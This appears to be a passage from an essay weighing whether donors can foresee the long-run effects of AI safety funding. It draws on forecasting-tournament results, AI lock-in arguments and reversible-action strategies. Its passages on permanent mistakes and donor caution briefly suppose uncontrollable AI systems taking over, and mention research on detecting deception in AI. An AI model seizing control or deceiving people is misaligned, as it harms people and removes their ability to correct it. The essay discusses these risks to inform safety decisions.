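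Critics reply that a new company also adds a competitor. If the leading company is twelve months ahead of its rivals, it can spend six months checking a dangerous model and still be first. If a safety-minded newcomer comes within a month of the leader, the same check would lose the leader its place unless the newcomer agrees to wait too. The newcomer also has to raise money and sell products, which gives it reasons to move fast. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, well above the $38 billion that *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had projected for the largest AI company at that point.

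Anthropic's early history fits both accounts. The company says it trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after rivals had narrowed the gap. Defenders can cite this as restraint that a less cautious company wouldn't have shown, while critics can answer that the restraint ended within about a year, once others had released their own models.

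Anthropic's effect should be judged by comparing the actual world with one that has other AI companies but not Anthropic. In that world, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or left the field, and its investors might have funded other laboratories. We can't observe any of these alternatives, and they don't all support the same conclusion about whether Anthropic has helped. There is good evidence that safety-minded people inside AI companies do useful research, but much weaker evidence about how their companies changed the AI race, which could have a larger effect than the research.

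### Forecasts of AI over one to four years

To judge how safety work will affect the arrival of advanced AI, a donor needs some idea of when that AI will arrive and what it will be like. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts on such questions between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They explained their forecasts and could earn money by persuading one another.

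The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could soon prove them wrong.

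Some participants had simpler explanations, such as that the written discussions were slow and tiring, and about half the experts dropped out. The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a community where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The probabilities people give for such events can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but had no measurement of how much less.

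By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, as it describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
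| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but not technology in general. They expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. So on these subjects, many of them may have reached their predictability horizon within three years.

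The more recent forecasts Todd reviewed missed by even more. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd says he hedged between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one continued.

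Some forecasts held up. Most people correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. But they have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, and someone who always predicts it will seem to have good judgment whenever it happens.

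The people with the best short-range forecasting records did not agree about the long-range risk, so those records give a donor little help in judging it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. One reason may be that the most and least worried participants had largely agreed on 45 questions about the near future, so the answers could reveal little about which side was right. More questions will resolve in 2030.

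These are all forecasts about the state of the world. Nobody in the tournament or in Todd's review was scored on whether a particular piece of safety work would help. A mistake about timing can keep safety work from helping. For example, an organization that expected advanced AI in the 2050s could have spent its money on training students who would be ready too late. Such mistakes are less likely to make the work harmful, unless the work speeds AI up.

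### If the future is settled soon

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that, even if all this is true, nobody needs to forecast very far. Suppose advanced AI arrives within about five years and locks in the world's institutions or values for a very long time. A donor would then only need to predict how the work she funds will affect those five years, because nothing afterwards would undo its effects.

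Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that it would be technically feasible for an institution run by AI systems to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it were powerful enough to defeat any rival. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and interpret old rules in new ways. An AI system could store its goals exactly, keep many copies and use them to correct errors. They did not claim that this outcome is bound to happen.

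William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that human extinction is not the only event this century that could change the very long run, and that early decisions about AI and about who controls resources in space could also have lasting effects.

The argument addresses two weak points in the case for longtermism. One is that the effects of our actions may not last long enough. Peru's mita, a colonial system of forced labor, may have left traces for 400 years, but Tarsney's model needs differences that last thousands. The other is that a reform achieves little if later generations would have made it anyway. If AI can make either a good outcome or a bad one permanent, the difference lasts, and a world that misses the good outcome now won't reach it later, which satisfies Tarsney's condition of complement persistence.

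Under Webb's formula, with the numbers Bernard took from aid trials, a forecast five years ahead keeps 92% of its weight and one 540 years ahead keeps only 10%. If everything is settled after five years, the weight stays at 92% however far ahead the forecast looks. Aid trials may be a poor guide to AI, but if outcomes are settled early, the sceptic can no longer argue that the forecast is worthless because the future is long.

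The strength of the sceptic's case now depends on whether we can predict five years ahead. We seem able to for some questions, since the nuclear experts whom Tetlock studied did well over much longer periods. But forecasters have been badly wrong about AI within two to four years, and experts struggled to beat simple benchmarks when they predicted the results of ordinary trials five or more years after treatment. The donor also has to predict an effect on the whole world, with no control group. The reply therefore leaves the donor with a far easier task than forecasting a million years ahead, but one at which people still have a poor record.

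### Permanent mistakes

The sceptic can also answer that a lasting outcome magnifies mistakes as much as successes. Permanence can even turn an act's expected value from positive to negative, because people normally correct mistakes. Suppose a reform has a 40% chance of doing one unit of good every year and a 60% chance of doing one unit of harm. If people keep a good reform for 100 years on average but repeal a bad one after 20, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 units, so it's worth trying even though it will probably go wrong. If AI instead makes either result last 10,000 years, the expected value is −2,000 units. We normally give well-meant experiments the benefit of the doubt partly because we can stop them.

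Safety research could contribute to such a mistake even if it works perfectly. A method that makes AI systems reliably follow a set of principles may work for bad principles too, and a dictator would benefit from an army or police force that never disobeys. Even people with good intentions can be wrong about what to preserve. The medieval longtermist whom Greaves and MacAskill imagine would probably have been glad to make her religion's authority permanent.

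But failing to do the research could also lead to a permanent outcome. If companies build AI systems that nobody can control, and those systems take over, people may never get another chance to correct anything. Preventing this resembles preventing extinction, whose far-future effects are easier to judge as good or bad than those of most actions. The comparison isn't exact, because after an asteroid kills everyone there may be no civilization on Earth for millions of years, whereas after an AI takeover there might be a civilization of machines. A donor who prefers human control has to think people would make better use of the future than the machines would. Most people do think so, with good reason if the machines' goals are an accident of training, but this is a judgement about values as well as survival.

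### What a cautious donor can do

One response is to choose work that also helps people soon. Better ways of detecting deception in AI systems, for example, would protect people who use those systems now, so the money isn't wasted even if the long-run effects cancel out. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates more on research likely to help immediately or within six to 18 months, a period over which people can see whether it worked. But whatever makes AI more useful today may also speed up its development, which Christiano's critics say happened with human feedback.

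Another way to handle this uncertainty is to favour steps that can be reversed. If we expect to know more later, keeping our options open is valuable even when we can't say which one is right. For example, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but not one it has published for anyone to download. The same reasoning favours temporary rules over permanent ones, and arrangements that prevent any single group from settling the future early.

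Reversible steps aren't always safe. A careful company can resume work after a pause, but it can't regain the months in which a less careful rival moved ahead. And if someone else is about to fix the outcome permanently, a donor who takes only reversible steps may leave the decision to them. Near-term work is easier to check, and reversible work limits the damage when nobody can check, but the two can conflict. For example, researchers who publish a new training method help other laboratories at once, but can't take it back if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

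A donor can also judge each project separately rather than AI safety as a whole. Christiano himself says that research on human feedback isn't automatically net positive and that researchers should show how it addresses an important failure. One approach he favours is deliberately creating small examples of dangerous behaviour so that people can study them. One commenter objected that the most realistic examples would require building the abilities that make AI dangerous. A donor could ask the researchers to say in advance which abilities they would have to create, what result would make them stop, and who outside the project would check.
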